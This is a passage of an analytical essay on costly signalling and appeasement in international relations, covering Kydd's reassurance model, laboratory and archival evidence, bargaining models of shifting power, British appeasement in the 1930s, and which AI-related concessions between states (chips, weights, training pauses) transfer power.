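Offensive realists say that a concession is either too risky for an honest state or so safe that a dishonest one will make it too. Kydd shows that in his game there is always a size in between that an honest state will concede and a dishonest one will not. Yet the calculation above also supports the realists to some extent, because at a trust of 0.05 the opening round has to be between 10 and 11 percent as important as the main one, and no government can measure the stakes of a treaty that finely.

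Critics including Glaser answer that assuming the worst is itself risky. According to Yoder and Haynes, Glaser and Kydd also argue that a rational government cannot ignore evidence that the worst is unlikely. Yoder and Haynes therefore reject offensive realism as a theory of rational states, but allow that it may describe how people behave. Their laboratory tests give some support to that possibility.

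Uncertainty about what a rival would welcome can make a state's signals more honest. *Offsetting Uncertainty* (Haynes and Yoder, 2020) considers issues on which states disagree about what counts as cooperation. To look friendly, a state has to know what its rival would regard as friendly. If it does not, it has little reason to pretend and may as well pursue what it really wants, so the rival can learn its aims from its conduct. The paper applies this argument to the split between China and the Soviet Union. The argument seems less helpful for arms restraint, where both sides usually know which actions the other would welcome.

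Much of the dispute depends on how confident a state has to be. Suppose that nine in ten security seekers would make a certain concession and three in ten greedy states would fake it. A government that began at even odds should be 75 percent sure that its rival is a security seeker after seeing the concession. If security seekers reliably cooperate, that is enough for the ordinary rivalry of the previous section, where the threshold was 67 percent, but not when exploitation is decisive and the threshold is 92 percent. Two more such concessions would raise the figure to 96 percent if each were independent evidence, but a greedy state that has decided to fake one will probably fake the others as well. In his chapter *Against Optimism*, Rosato rejects the idea that several weak clues add up to a dependable one, and his argument is strongest when a single deception could produce them all.

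None of these replies solves the problem of future intentions. In Kydd's game a state keeps the same type in both rounds, but real governments change. If a security seeker had a 5 percent chance of turning greedy each year, and greedy states never turned back, a rival that was certain today that a state was a security seeker should be only about 60 percent sure that it would still be one in ten years. How much this matters depends on how long the cooperation commits a state. A government that can withdraw its concession within a year, before the rival has gained much from it, has to be right about the rival's intentions only for that year.

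## How signals of good intent are read in experiments and in governments

In Kydd's model, a concession of the right size distinguishes security seekers from greedy states if both sides reason correctly about how much each type would lose by making it. Real people may reason differently. Evidence on how they reason comes from a laboratory, government archives and surveys.

### A laboratory test of Kydd's model

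Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play the two-round game at Purdue University. The 18 sessions ran for 24 to 43 games each and produced 8,046 observations in total. In every game, the experimenters paired players at random and made each one either a security seeker or greedy. Players knew the chance that their partner was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Players could not talk to each other.

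The main round used the payoffs given earlier for the two types, converted so that nobody could lose money. A payoff of 2 became $1, 1 became 67 cents, 0 became 33 cents and −1 became nothing. The opening round multiplied these sums by an α of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After the opening round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize, and said how confident they were. Then they played the main round.

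The stakes in the opening round (α) had the effects that Kydd's model predicts. Both types of player cooperated less as the stakes rose. Security seekers cooperated about equally often when α was 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and less often above that, while cooperation by greedy players dropped sharply between 0.2 and 0.4. Cooperation was therefore better evidence that a player was a security seeker when the stakes were higher. Security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative opening moves when α was 0.2, and nearly 85 percent when it was 2. Players' trust also rose more after a cooperative move at higher stakes. Pairs of security seekers did best in the main round after middling stakes, when opening cooperation was both fairly common and fairly informative.

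But people cooperated much less than the model predicts.

| Behaviour of security seekers | Model | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the opening round when it was the better choice | 100% | 57% |
| Both cooperated in the main round, high trust, best stakes (α = 1) | 100% | 54% |
| Both cooperated in the main round, low trust, middling stakes | 100% at α = 0.8 and 1 | 20–40% |

Greedy players also cooperated less than the model predicted, so deceptive restraint was less common than expected. Cooperation gave some information about a player's type even at high trust and low stakes, where the model predicts that both types cooperate at first.

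Caution cost the security seekers money. With trust at two thirds and α at 0.6, a security seeker could expect 91 cents from cooperating in the opening round and 65 cents from defecting, even allowing for how other players behaved. Dislike of risk may explain some of the defections, but it would not explain why those who defected when they should have cooperated also judged their partners less accurately. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 among those who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent. Yoder and Haynes think some people are disposed to assume the worst, as offensive realists say all states must.

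Initial trust also mattered more than Kydd had suggested. Low trust made security seekers less willing to try reassurance and less likely to succeed. This is consistent with his mathematics, in which the range of suitable stakes narrows as trust falls, but it suggests that people have trouble finding a narrow range.

### What students can show about states

The experiment tested the model under nearly ideal conditions. Everybody knew the payoffs, the odds and what counted as cooperation, and the model predicted that all pairs of security seekers would cooperate in the main round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Misunderstood gestures and disputed facts cannot explain why reassurance fails in such a setting. Confusion about the rules is also an unlikely explanation, because the students came from a highly ranked economics programme and their behaviour changed little with practice.

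The percentages should not be applied to governments. Officials have staff, more experience and the chance to talk to the other side, which might help them do better than students. But they also have much more to fear, because a government that trusts wrongly may lose a war, while a player in the laboratory at worst earned nothing in a game that ended within minutes and then got a new partner. The finding that moderate stakes work best seems more likely to carry over than the finding that reassurance fails about half the time under good conditions.

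The students also had no reason to argue about why a partner had cooperated, because the experimenters had told them what each type of partner wanted. Governments, which aren't told what their rivals want, often argue about why a rival has cooperated.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how governments judge a rival's long-term aims, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews with former officials. Her 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*, covers the same three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the Carter and second Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union.

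She compared three explanations of how observers infer a rival's intentions. They might judge by the size of the rival's forces, or by costly actions such as withdrawing from a foreign war. Or they might attend selectively, with leaders favouring vivid information that fits their own theories and intelligence agencies favouring whatever they are best at measuring. She checked in each case whether assessments changed when the supposed evidence changed and whether officials gave that evidence as their reason, and found that selective attention fitted best.

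The Reagan case should have been an easy one for costly signals. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that required larger cuts from the Soviet side. In 1988 he announced and began a withdrawal from Afghanistan, and proposed competitive elections, secret ballots and an independent judiciary.

President Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, gradually changed their minds about the Soviet Union. They thought that leaving Afghanistan broke the Soviet rule of never giving up a country that communists held. By the Moscow summit in May 1988, Reagan was saying that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era". He also gave weight to things that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. The two men had held four summits, and Reagan had come to regard Gorbachev as a friend. Reagan had privately handed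 over lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some received exit permits.

Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense for most of Reagan's presidency, knew of the same concessions but wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that the Soviet Union had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". Yarhi-Milo notes that Weinberger had met Soviet leaders less often and seems to have treated Gorbachev's continuing belief in communism as the decisive evidence. Weinberger's initial hawkish views cannot fully explain why he was unpersuaded, because Reagan's had been closer to his than to Shultz's.

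US intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions mostly by counting weapons. They believed the Soviet Union was still modernising its forces, and they explained Gorbachev's concessions as tactics to relieve a weak economy of the arms race and to reduce Western support for new NATO weapons by presenting a friendlier image. Reagan and Shultz had changed their assessment by mid-1988, but the agencies' joint estimates did not change until mid-1989. Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 of large one-sided cuts to his forces in Eastern Europe had little effect on American estimates of the military balance, which changed in late 1989, after the cuts had begun. The agencies' reasoning was also partly circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces and then inferred intentions from those projections.

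Officials disagreed about hostile acts as well. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter decided Moscow was expansionist. He took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal, because he had come away from his summit with Leonid Brezhnev that June feeling that they understood each other. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had reached the same conclusion about Moscow much earlier, from Soviet conduct in Africa. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was mainly defensive and never came to share their view.

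Yarhi-Milo deliberately leaves open whether any of these people judged correctly. Personal impressions helped Reagan to recognise a real change, if one accepts that Gorbachev was sincere, but Neville Chamberlain trusted his impressions of Hitler in much the same way. In Reagan's case, the meetings and the concessions happened over the same period, so the archives cannot show whether either alone would have persuaded him. All three cases are about Western democracies judging dictatorships, so they are weaker evidence of how leaders in Beijing would interpret an American concession.

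### Why the same concession can divide its audience

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested whether the effect of a concession depends on who receives it. They ran two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so the concession drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and his co-authors attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept information that fits one's outlook and find fault with information that does not.

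Opinions can also diverge without any such bias if people disagree about what a greedy state would do. Suppose two officials both think that 90 percent of security seekers would make a certain concession. The first is 60 percent sure that the rival is a security seeker and thinks that 30 percent of greedy states would make the concession too. If the rival makes it, her confidence that the rival is a security seeker should rise to 82 percent. The second starts at 20 percent and thinks that 80 percent of greedy states would make the concession as a trick, so his confidence should rise only to 22 percent. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 60, although both reason correctly from their beliefs.

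*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found that people saw the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some of this caution is sensible, since greedy states usually have more reason to look peaceful than peaceful states have to look greedy, and withdrawn troops can return. Still, a government that makes a large concession and then a small show of force should expect many foreigners to judge it by the show of force. It is uncertain how far officials share the public's habits, though Weinberger's reaction fits both surveys.

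### What a sender can do

A suspicious receiver can usually think of a reason a greedy state would have made the same concession. The rival may be out of money, giving in to pressure, or lying.

Economic need could explain Gorbachev's arms proposals, because the Soviet Union did need to spend less on weapons. It was harder to explain his political reforms that way, since competitive elections save no money. A state that wants rivals to see its restraint as a sign of good intent should therefore include a step that its own difficulties would not have forced, and should preferably act before those difficulties are obvious.

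If a state concedes after a threat, the rival may conclude only that threats work, and an unprompted concession avoids this. Yet Reagan gave particular credit to steps he had asked for himself. From 1987 he publicly named actions that would show a change in Soviet intentions, including leaving Afghanistan, allowing more emigration and being more open about security policy. An honest state can learn from such requests what the receiver will accept as evidence, but a dishonest state can also learn what to imitate. The requests are most useful when the action would be a serious loss to a state planning aggression, such as leaving Afghanistan rather than issuing a few exit permits.

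A sender suspected of deceit can choose a concession that even the sceptic thinks a greedy state would refuse to make. If the second official in the example believed that only 10 percent of greedy states would make a particular concession, seeing it should raise his trust from 20 to 69 percent. Since intelligence agencies attend to weapons they can count, it also helps to carry out cuts quickly and let foreigners observe them, instead of relying on the announcement.

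Larger concessions are a less reliable remedy than they seem. In the simple example of the previous section, a security seeker gained 2 from being trusted and could prove its type by conceding between 1.5 and 2. If the receiver is only 50 percent likely to believe the concession, the security seeker's expected gain falls to 1, so it will not concede 1.5. The greedy state's expected gain also halves, however, so a concession of between 0.75 and 1 would now separate the types. But a sceptical receiver will probably assume that either type would make so small a concession, even though its own scepticism means that only a security seeker would.

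Recent theory has begun to apply costly signals to AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may soon gain a decisive advantage from AI. To avoid a preventive war, the state wants to convince its rival that it would not use this advantage to override the rival's sovereignty. The paper analyses four kinds of signal, including sunk costs, which the state incurs whatever it does later, and tying hands, which penalises the state only if it breaks its word. The paper uses game theory and does not test how people respond to these signals. If officials discount AI concessions as they discounted Soviet arms cuts, a signal that works in the model could still leave the rival afraid enough to attack.

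A sender also has to consider whose opinion matters. Gorbachev never persuaded Weinberger, and American intelligence estimates lagged about a year behind Reagan's view of him. But he had persuaded Reagan and Shultz, who formed their views largely without the estimates.

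## How a concession can strengthen an aggressive rival

Gorbachev's withdrawal from Afghanistan gave the United States little that it could have used against the Soviet Union. Other concessions are more dangerous to the state that makes them. If the rival is greedy, a concession can do harm in three ways:

- It can transfer power. The rival gets something that helps it fight, such as a fortified border, and can then demand more.
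- It can suggest weak resolve. The balance of forces stays the same, but the rival, or another state that is watching, now expects the conceder to give up more without a fight.
- It can use up time. If the rival's power is growing anyway, a war postponed is a war fought on worse terms.

These harms can occur separately. Selling machine tools to a rival in a calm year makes the rival more powerful without making the seller look weak. A state that apologises under threat may look weak even though it hands nothing over.

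### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a stake worth 100, of which the defender holds 75 and the rival 25. The rival would win a war with probability 0.4, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The rival therefore values war at 40 − 10 = 30, which is more than the 25 it has, so it will fight if the defender concedes nothing. The defender values war at 60 − 10 = 50.

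If the defender concedes 10, it keeps 65 and the rival has 35, which is more than the rival would get from war. A rival with limited aims stops there. This can be any state that wants something specific and is content once it has it, whether or not it is a security seeker. A greedy rival stops only if it cannot get more.

How much more it can get depends on what the concession did to the balance of power. If the 10 units included a mountain pass that raises the rival's chance of winning to 0.6, war would now leave the defender only 40 − 10 = 30. A greedy rival can keep making demands until the defender is down to 30, because the defender would do no better by fighting. If q is the probability that the rival's aims are limited, conceding pays when

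65q + 30(1 − q) ≥ 50, or q ≥ 0.57.

The trust threshold applies here too. A needless war lowers the defender's payoff by 15 (65 − 50), and misplaced trust lowers it by 20 (50 − 30).

| Rival's chance of winning after the concession | What war would then leave the defender | Lowest probability of limited aims at which conceding pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no change) | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 0.57 |
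| 0.8 | 10 | 0.73 |

If power does not shift, conceding is safe whatever the rival wants. A greedy rival can push the defender no lower than 50, which is what the defender would have had by refusing at the start.

A reputation for weakness can still cause a war in that case. Suppose the defender holds 65 and would fight rather than give up another 20. The rival can keep its 35, or demand the 20 and end up with 55 if the defender yields and 30 if it fights. The demand is worth making if the rival thinks the defender is more than 20 percent likely to yield. If the concession raised the rival's estimate from 10 percent to 30, it led to a war that the rival would have avoided had it judged the defender correctly. The defender loses 15 in the war but is no worse off than if it had refused the first demand.

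Delay can weaken the defender, just as losing territory does. If the rival's chance of winning rises by 0.05 a year without any help, a concession that delays war by two years lowers the defender's war value from 50 to 40, as in the second row of the table. But delay can also help the defender. If the defender is rearming faster and the rival's chance would fall to 0.3, delay raises the defender's war value to 60. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* allows for this by defining appeasement as an attempt to avoid war "at least in the short term", which a government may make while it prepares to fight.

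### When a declining state should stop conceding

Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, modelled a declining state, such as Britain in the 1930s, that does not know what a rising rival wants. The declining state would rather appease than fight a rival with limited aims, but if the rival's aims are unlimited, it would rather fight before its own position weakens further. Standing firm early leaves it stronger if war comes, but makes it more likely to fight a war it could have avoided. Powell found that the declining state generally starts by making a series of concessions to appease the rival.

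*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) describes a 1995 version of Powell's model as a game of timing. The pace of concessions is fixed in advance. The declining state decides when to stop conceding and fight, and the rising state decides when to stop making demands.

A series of concessions makes sense because each new demand is evidence about the rival's aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the declining state is at first 80 percent sure its rival's aims are limited. Each concession satisfies half of the limited-aims rivals that are still making demands, and no unlimited ones. A second demand should then lower the state's confidence to 67 percent, and a third to 50 percent. If it needs 57 percent confidence to justify another concession, it concedes twice and fights at the third demand, when it is weaker than it was at the first. A patient greedy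 rival can also mislead the state through deceptive restraint, by pausing after each concession.

### Small slices and sudden jumps

In Fearon's own model, two states bargain over territory, and each knows the other's aims. The share each holds this year determines its chance of winning a war next year. One state makes a demand each year, and the other accepts it or fights. If the territory can be divided finely and the odds of victory change smoothly with each state's share, war never happens. The demanding state often takes a series of slices, each just too small for the other to fight over.

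Suppose that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, that each state values next year's benefits at nine tenths of this year's, and that the defender would lose as much from fighting as it would gain from controlling all the territory for one year. Under Fearon's formula, the demanding state then gains another 1 percent of the whole territory every year, so a defender that starts with half has nothing left after 50 years. If the territory had no military value, the demanding state could take 10 percent at once but no more after that. The defender therefore gives up less at a time when concessions transfer power, but it eventually loses all its territory.

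How much the weaker side loses depends on how much extra territory adds to a state's strength. It is likely to lose all or nearly all it has if small changes in resources greatly shift the odds of victory. If they shift the odds only a little, concessions stop once the two sides are roughly balanced.

War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in the rival's power. Fearon's examples are rivers, mountain ranges and the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria. Both sides might prefer a limited transfer to a war. In the worked example, the defender would rather have 65 than 50, and the rival would rather have 35 than 30. But the rival cannot commit to stopping at 35 once it can take more. A defender that knows this may choose to fight while the odds still favour it.

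### Conceding to one challenger while others watch

A state with several possible challengers has to consider what the others will learn if it concedes to one. The standard argument, which economists developed for chain stores facing new competitors, is that even a weak state should fight the first challenger so that later ones think it is strong. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) shows that this advice can fail when fighting uses up the resources the state needs for the next fight.

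In one model, a central state faces two challengers, one after the other, and each can comply with its demand or refuse. If a challenger complies, the central state gains as much as the challenger loses. If it refuses, the central state can drop the demand or fight. A strong central state that fights gets what it demanded, and a weak one gets nothing. The challengers do not know whether the central state is strong or weak.

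Suppose each demand is worth 15, each side loses 10 in a fight, and the challengers think there is a 75 percent chance that the central state is strong. If fighting did not weaken it, even a weak state would benefit from fighting the first challenger, because it would lose 10 but then collect 15 from the second. But suppose one fight halves what a strong state can win in the next. After fighting once, it could gain only 7.5 from a second fight, in which it would lose 10. The second challenger knows that the state will not fight again and refuses its demand, so the strong state ends up with only the 5 it gained from the first fight.

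If the state lets the first challenger go, it keeps its strength. The second challenger then expects to lose 18.75 by refusing (a 75 percent chance of losing 25) and 15 by complying, so it complies and the state ends up with 15. Weak states can do the same, and because strong states also concede, a concession doesn't reveal weakness. In Treisman's model, fighting to build a reputation cannot work if one fight more than halves what the state could win in the next.

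Britain in the 1890s fits this pattern. It accepted arbitration of the border between Venezuela and British Guiana after President Cleveland threatened to resist Britain, and later gave way to the United States over a Central American canal and the Alaskan border. At the height of the Boer War, Britain had 300,000 troops in South Africa, and its government worried more about France and Russia than about the Americans. France did not conclude from the Venezuelan retreat that Britain would yield to it too. When French and British forces met at Fashoda in the Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

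Spain under Philip IV did the opposite. His ministers treated every challenge as a test of Spain's reputation, and one argued in 1625 that the lack of money was serious but reputation mattered more. Intervening in Italy forced Spain to cut spending on its forces in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped up their attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. By 1640 Catalonia and Portugal were in revolt. Treisman presents both cases as illustrations, not tests. Spain's decline also had other causes, including plague and economic depression.

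Treisman's argument applies only to some concessions. In his model, the first challenger does not become more dangerous after winning a concession, and he accepts that giving in is never rational if a challenger could destroy the state in one step. The argument also assumes that the state needs to save its strength for other challengers. Machiavelli warned that a ruler who yields to a threat will face further demands, but added that this holds for a ruler with only one enemy. A race for superintelligence between the United States and China is closer to that case than to Britain's position in 1898.

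### Does backing down harm later credibility?

The nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling gave the reputation argument its best-known modern form in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He observed that many territories are not worth a war, so a threat to fight for them can easily sound like a bluff. He also argued that a state's threats depend on one another. If it abandons a commitment in a minor place, rivals may doubt its commitments in major ones, so it may have reason to fight for something of little value in itself.

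The political scientist Daryl Press disagrees. He argues that a rival will believe a threat if the state has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so, even if the state has bluffed before (reported in Marquez, 2014, *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*). His main evidence comes from the 1930s. In *The Credibility of Power*, he found that German leaders did not judge Britain and France by their record of keeping commitments. Hitler did say in 1939 that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were "worms", but Press found that the military balance drove much of German reasoning (cited in The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'*).

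Defenders of the reputation argument question how sceptics use records of leaders' discussions. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* notes that sceptics often dismiss past behaviour because leaders in a crisis talk more about an opponent's capabilities and resolve. But leaders may judge that resolve by the opponent's past behaviour, even if nobody mentions it. The records can therefore show that power mattered without ruling out that reputation did too.

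Treisman's model suggests that a state's retreat mainly indicates how it would act in cases with similar stakes and costs. A state that gives way to avoid a nuclear war reveals little about whether it would fight a weak opponent. The United States withdrew from Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about American resolve, but Osama bin Laden, who hoped to drive American forces out of the region, later cited the withdrawal as a sign of softness.

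If Press is right that rivals judge a state's credibility by its current power and interests, a concession that changes neither should do little harm to that credibility. But a concession that transfers power to a rival would weaken every threat the state makes afterwards.

### Which AI concessions transfer power

The same distinction applies to AI. The test is whether the rival would be stronger the next day if the agreement collapsed overnight.

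| Concession | What the rival gains at once | If the agreement collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Selling it advanced chips | More compute | It keeps the chips, though the seller can refuse to supply more |
| Giving it model weights | A finished model, without the work of training one | It keeps its copy |
| Publishing training methods | Knowledge that makes its own research cheaper | It still knows them, as does everyone else |
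| Pausing a training run | Nothing | The conceder resumes, having lost the time |
| Postponing new data centres | Nothing | The conceder starts building later than it could have |
| Delaying military use of a system | Nothing | The conceder deploys the system late |

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numerical values it acquires in training, can run the model if they have enough suitable chips. Chips resemble Fearon's slices of territory because a government can sell a few and watch what the buyer does before deciding whether to sell more. Weights are more like the Golan Heights because a state hands over the whole model or nothing, and the rival's power increases suddenly if that model is far ahead of its own. Publishing a method can have the same effect if the method was the main thing the rival lacked.

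The concessions in the last three rows only forgo a gain, but if the rival keeps working, the conceder's lead still shrinks for as long as the restraint lasts. The declining state in Powell's model loses ground in the same way while it waits. A state that pauses for three months and then discovers that its rival did not pause loses about three months of its lead, plus whatever time it needs to restart. That loss is small if the lead was two years, but it could decide the outcome if the lead was four months and the rival was close to a decisive advantage of its own.

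## What British appeasement in the 1930s shows

Britain's concessions to Nazi Germany are the best-known example of appeasing an aggressive rival. Historians agree that the concessions failed to prevent a war, but still argue about why British leaders made them and which side gained more from the delay.

| Date | Event | What Germany gained |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 1935 | Anglo-German Naval Agreement | British consent to a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's, and to submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned |
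| 7 March 1936 | German troops enter the Rhineland | Control of a demilitarised zone on the French and Belgian borders |
| 12 March 1938 | German troops enter Austria | Austria's people, gold and industry, and a border around western Czechoslovakia on three sides |
| 30 September 1938 | Munich Agreement | The Sudetenland, Czechoslovakia's German-speaking and heavily fortified border region |
| 15 March 1939 | German troops occupy Prague | The rest of the Czech lands, with their arms and factories |
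| 31 March 1939 | British guarantee to Poland | Nothing: Britain promised to fight for Polish independence |

Britain negotiated only the naval agreement and Munich. In the other three cases Germany acted first, and Britain chose not to use force.

The steps also differed in how much they helped Germany to fight. The naval agreement covered ships that Germany mostly had not built. Three years later, according to the military historian Williamson Murray (2014), Germany's only major warships ready for combat were three pocket battleships. Moving troops into the Rhineland mattered more because it closed a route into Germany, although Get History's *Key facts about appeasement* puts the force that entered on the first day at only 22,000. While the zone had no German troops, the French army could have marched in if Hitler attacked one of France's eastern allies. Once Germany could fortify it,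 French promises to Czechoslovakia and Poland offered less protection.

### What Germany took from Czechoslovakia

Britain, France, Italy and Germany settled the terms at Munich without the Czechoslovak government. Hitler had demanded the Sudetenland in the name of its 3.5 million Germans, but the region also contained Czechoslovakia's mountain defences. Ragsdale, in *Soviets and Munich Crisis*, calls them the most formidable barrier to Hitler's plans in Eastern Europe. William Shirer's *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich* reports that Czechoslovakia also lost 66 percent of its coal and 70 percent of its iron and steel.

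Germany gained Czechoslovakia's weapons six months after Munich. Czechoslovakia could not resist the next demand without its fortifications, and German troops took Prague without a battle. Hitler told the Reichstag in April 1939 that they had seized 1,582 aircraft, 469 tanks, 2,175 field guns and more than a million rifles. Murray found that Czech arms equipped four German infantry divisions and all the Waffen SS divisions that invaded France in 1940. Germany had three armoured divisions at the time of Munich, all with light tanks. It had six a year later and ten in May 1940, three of which used Czech tanks. Those ten only just broke through the French defences in the Ardennes.

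Taking Czechoslovakia also relieved a German economy in serious trouble. Murray reports that German industry could not supply 59 percent of what the armed forces ordered before the war. The Reich Defence Committee judged that prolonging the Munich crisis past 10 October 1938 would have brought economic catastrophe. In January 1939 Hitler cut the forces' steel by 30 percent and their aluminium by 47 percent. Murray thinks these shortages helped persuade him to seize the rest of Czechoslovakia, which had raw materials, foreign exchange and the huge Skoda arms works.

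### Did British leaders misjudge Hitler's aims?

Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain hoped that Hitler's aims were limited. After their first meeting, in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler could be relied on to keep his word. Hitler then publicly declared that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe.

The belief that Hitler's aims were limited was less absurd than it now sounds. The Rhineland was German territory, and most Austrians and Sudetenlanders spoke German. A nationalist who wanted to unite Germans in one state would have made the same demands as a conqueror who wanted Eastern Europe, so British officials could not tell from the demands which of the two they faced. They could tell once Hitler seized Prague, because its people were Czech. There was earlier evidence of wider aims, including Hitler's call in *Mein Kampf* for living space in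 the east. The historian A. J. P. Taylor stressed how much Hitler improvised, but Hitler could have improvised the timing of his conquests without having any limit in mind. Niall Ferguson accepts that he improvised during the crises of the mid-1930s, but contrasts his recklessness with the caution of earlier German leaders.

In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that British leaders understood the Nazi menace and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. Britain's steady rearmament supports their argument to some extent, but a government that was merely unsure of Hitler's intentions would have rearmed too.

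Events after Munich fit their account less well. Chamberlain's close adviser Sir Horace Wilson told him not to change defence policy, in case this provoked Germany. This advice was consistent with the spiral model, and it made sense only if Germany was arming out of fear. Wilson, at least, does not seem to have been preparing for a war he thought certain.

### Did Munich buy useful time?

Ripsman and Levy argue that Britain was mainly buying time. In their account, British leaders believed by 1936 that the military balance had already shifted towards Germany, and they expected rearmament to reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

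The most direct support is a secret note of 20 September 1938 by Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence (Ismay 1938, *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet*). Ismay conceded that absorbing Czechoslovakia would make Germany stronger, particularly on land. But he argued that Britain could use a delay to improve its air defences, which would substantially reduce what he considered Germany's only chance of a quick victory. He concluded that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months.

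The note shows that people were making the argument, but it came too late to explain the main decision. On 15 September, Chamberlain had accepted the principle of giving up the Sudetenland, and on the 19th Britain and France had put the plan to Prague.

Output figures show why delaying war looked attractive to Britain. The spending shares below come from Berenice Carroll's *Design for Total War* and the aircraft numbers from Richard Overy's *The Air War*. The 1939 figures include four months of war.

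| | Britain, 1938 | Britain, 1939 | Germany, 1938 | Germany, 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending as a share of national output | 8% | 22% | 17% | 23% |
| Aircraft built | 2,827 | 7,940 | 5,235 | 8,295 |

British aircraft production almost tripled, while Germany's rose by less than 60 percent. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the Munich agreement, recorded in *The Gathering Storm* that Britain had five squadrons of modern fighters in September 1938 and 26 by the following July. Over the same period, radar coverage grew from a few stations around the Thames estuary to a chain along the east and south coasts.

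Murray, the sharpest critic of the buying-time account, points out that the government did little with the time it was supposedly buying. After Munich it ordered more fighters only by extending a two-year contract to three, without asking for faster production. The navy got some minesweepers, twenty escort vessels and permission to buy armour plate from Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain resisted a larger army budget until late February 1939, although the army could have sent only two poorly equipped divisions to the continent during the Munich crisis.

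This counts against the idea that ministers gave up the Sudetenland *in order to* rearm, although the year still had some value because factories were delivering aircraft the government had ordered earlier. The political scientist Christopher Layne offers a version of the idea that is less vulnerable to this objection. He argues that Chamberlain wanted enough air power to deter Germany from fighting at all, and a government with that aim could neglect its army.

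Who gained more depends on whether one looks at the war on land or in the air. Both halves of Ismay's forecast came true in 1940, when Germany's stronger army defeated France in six weeks and Britain's stronger air defences then held off the Luftwaffe, the German air force. But Germany's victory on land also made its air force more dangerous to Britain. In 1938 the Luftwaffe could not have done much to Britain. Barely half its aircraft were ready to fly, its bombers were obsolete, and they would have had to start from Germany. One of its own staff officers thought it could inflict only pinpricks. By 1940 it was flying from captured airfields across the Channel. Britain had used the year to prepare for an attack that Germany could not yet make, but it had first given up a position on land that might have prevented that attack altogether.

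The bargain therefore looks bad for Britain and France together. It is harder to judge for Britain alone, because nobody knows whether France would have held out in a war that began in 1938. Some of Germany's later advantage had little to do with the Sudetenland. The Soviet Union supplied Germany with raw materials after August 1939, which weakened the British naval blockade, and Murray sees little chance that it would have done so a year earlier.

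### Limits at home and in the empire

A third explanation is that Britain had little choice. In late 1937 the chiefs of staff warned that they could not foresee a time when Britain could protect the empire against Germany, Italy and Japan at once. The Treasury feared that rapid rearmament would ruin the finances Britain would need in a long war. Canada and South Africa were reluctant to fight over Czechoslovakia, and the losses of 1914–18 had made British voters and ministers wary of another war.

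Geography seemed to rule out a British guarantee to Czechoslovakia. Papers at History Commons include Chamberlain's request that the chiefs of staff study two options, a coalition to defend Czechoslovakia and a promise to support France if France defended it. On 20 March 1938 he told his sister that he had given up any idea of a guarantee, because anyone could see from the map that neither Britain nor France could save the country.

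These limits were real, but ministers may have overestimated them. Murray suspects that the chiefs exaggerated the danger to get more money for defence. On 23 September, three days after Ismay's note, the chiefs told the government that they were confident of the ultimate outcome of a war. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, said several times that the Allies would probably win, though ministers who agreed could still dread the damage a war would do.

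A state with several enemies also has more reason to concede to the lesser ones than to the most dangerous one. Ripsman and Levy describe this as a separate kind of appeasement, in which a state placates secondary rivals to concentrate on the greatest threat. Britain did this in the 1890s, when it gave way to the United States and stood up to France. But in 1938 it conceded most to Germany, its most dangerous rival.

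When Britain gave Poland its guarantee in March 1939, the empire was no easier to defend than before, but the evidence about Hitler had changed. Even then, the guarantee may not have been a full break with appeasement. The thesis *British policy in Europe from the Munich Agreement to the Polish Guarantee* argues that Chamberlain never abandoned appeasement during the six months it covers, and that he tied Britain to Poland instead of the Soviet Union partly to avoid leading an anti-German bloc.

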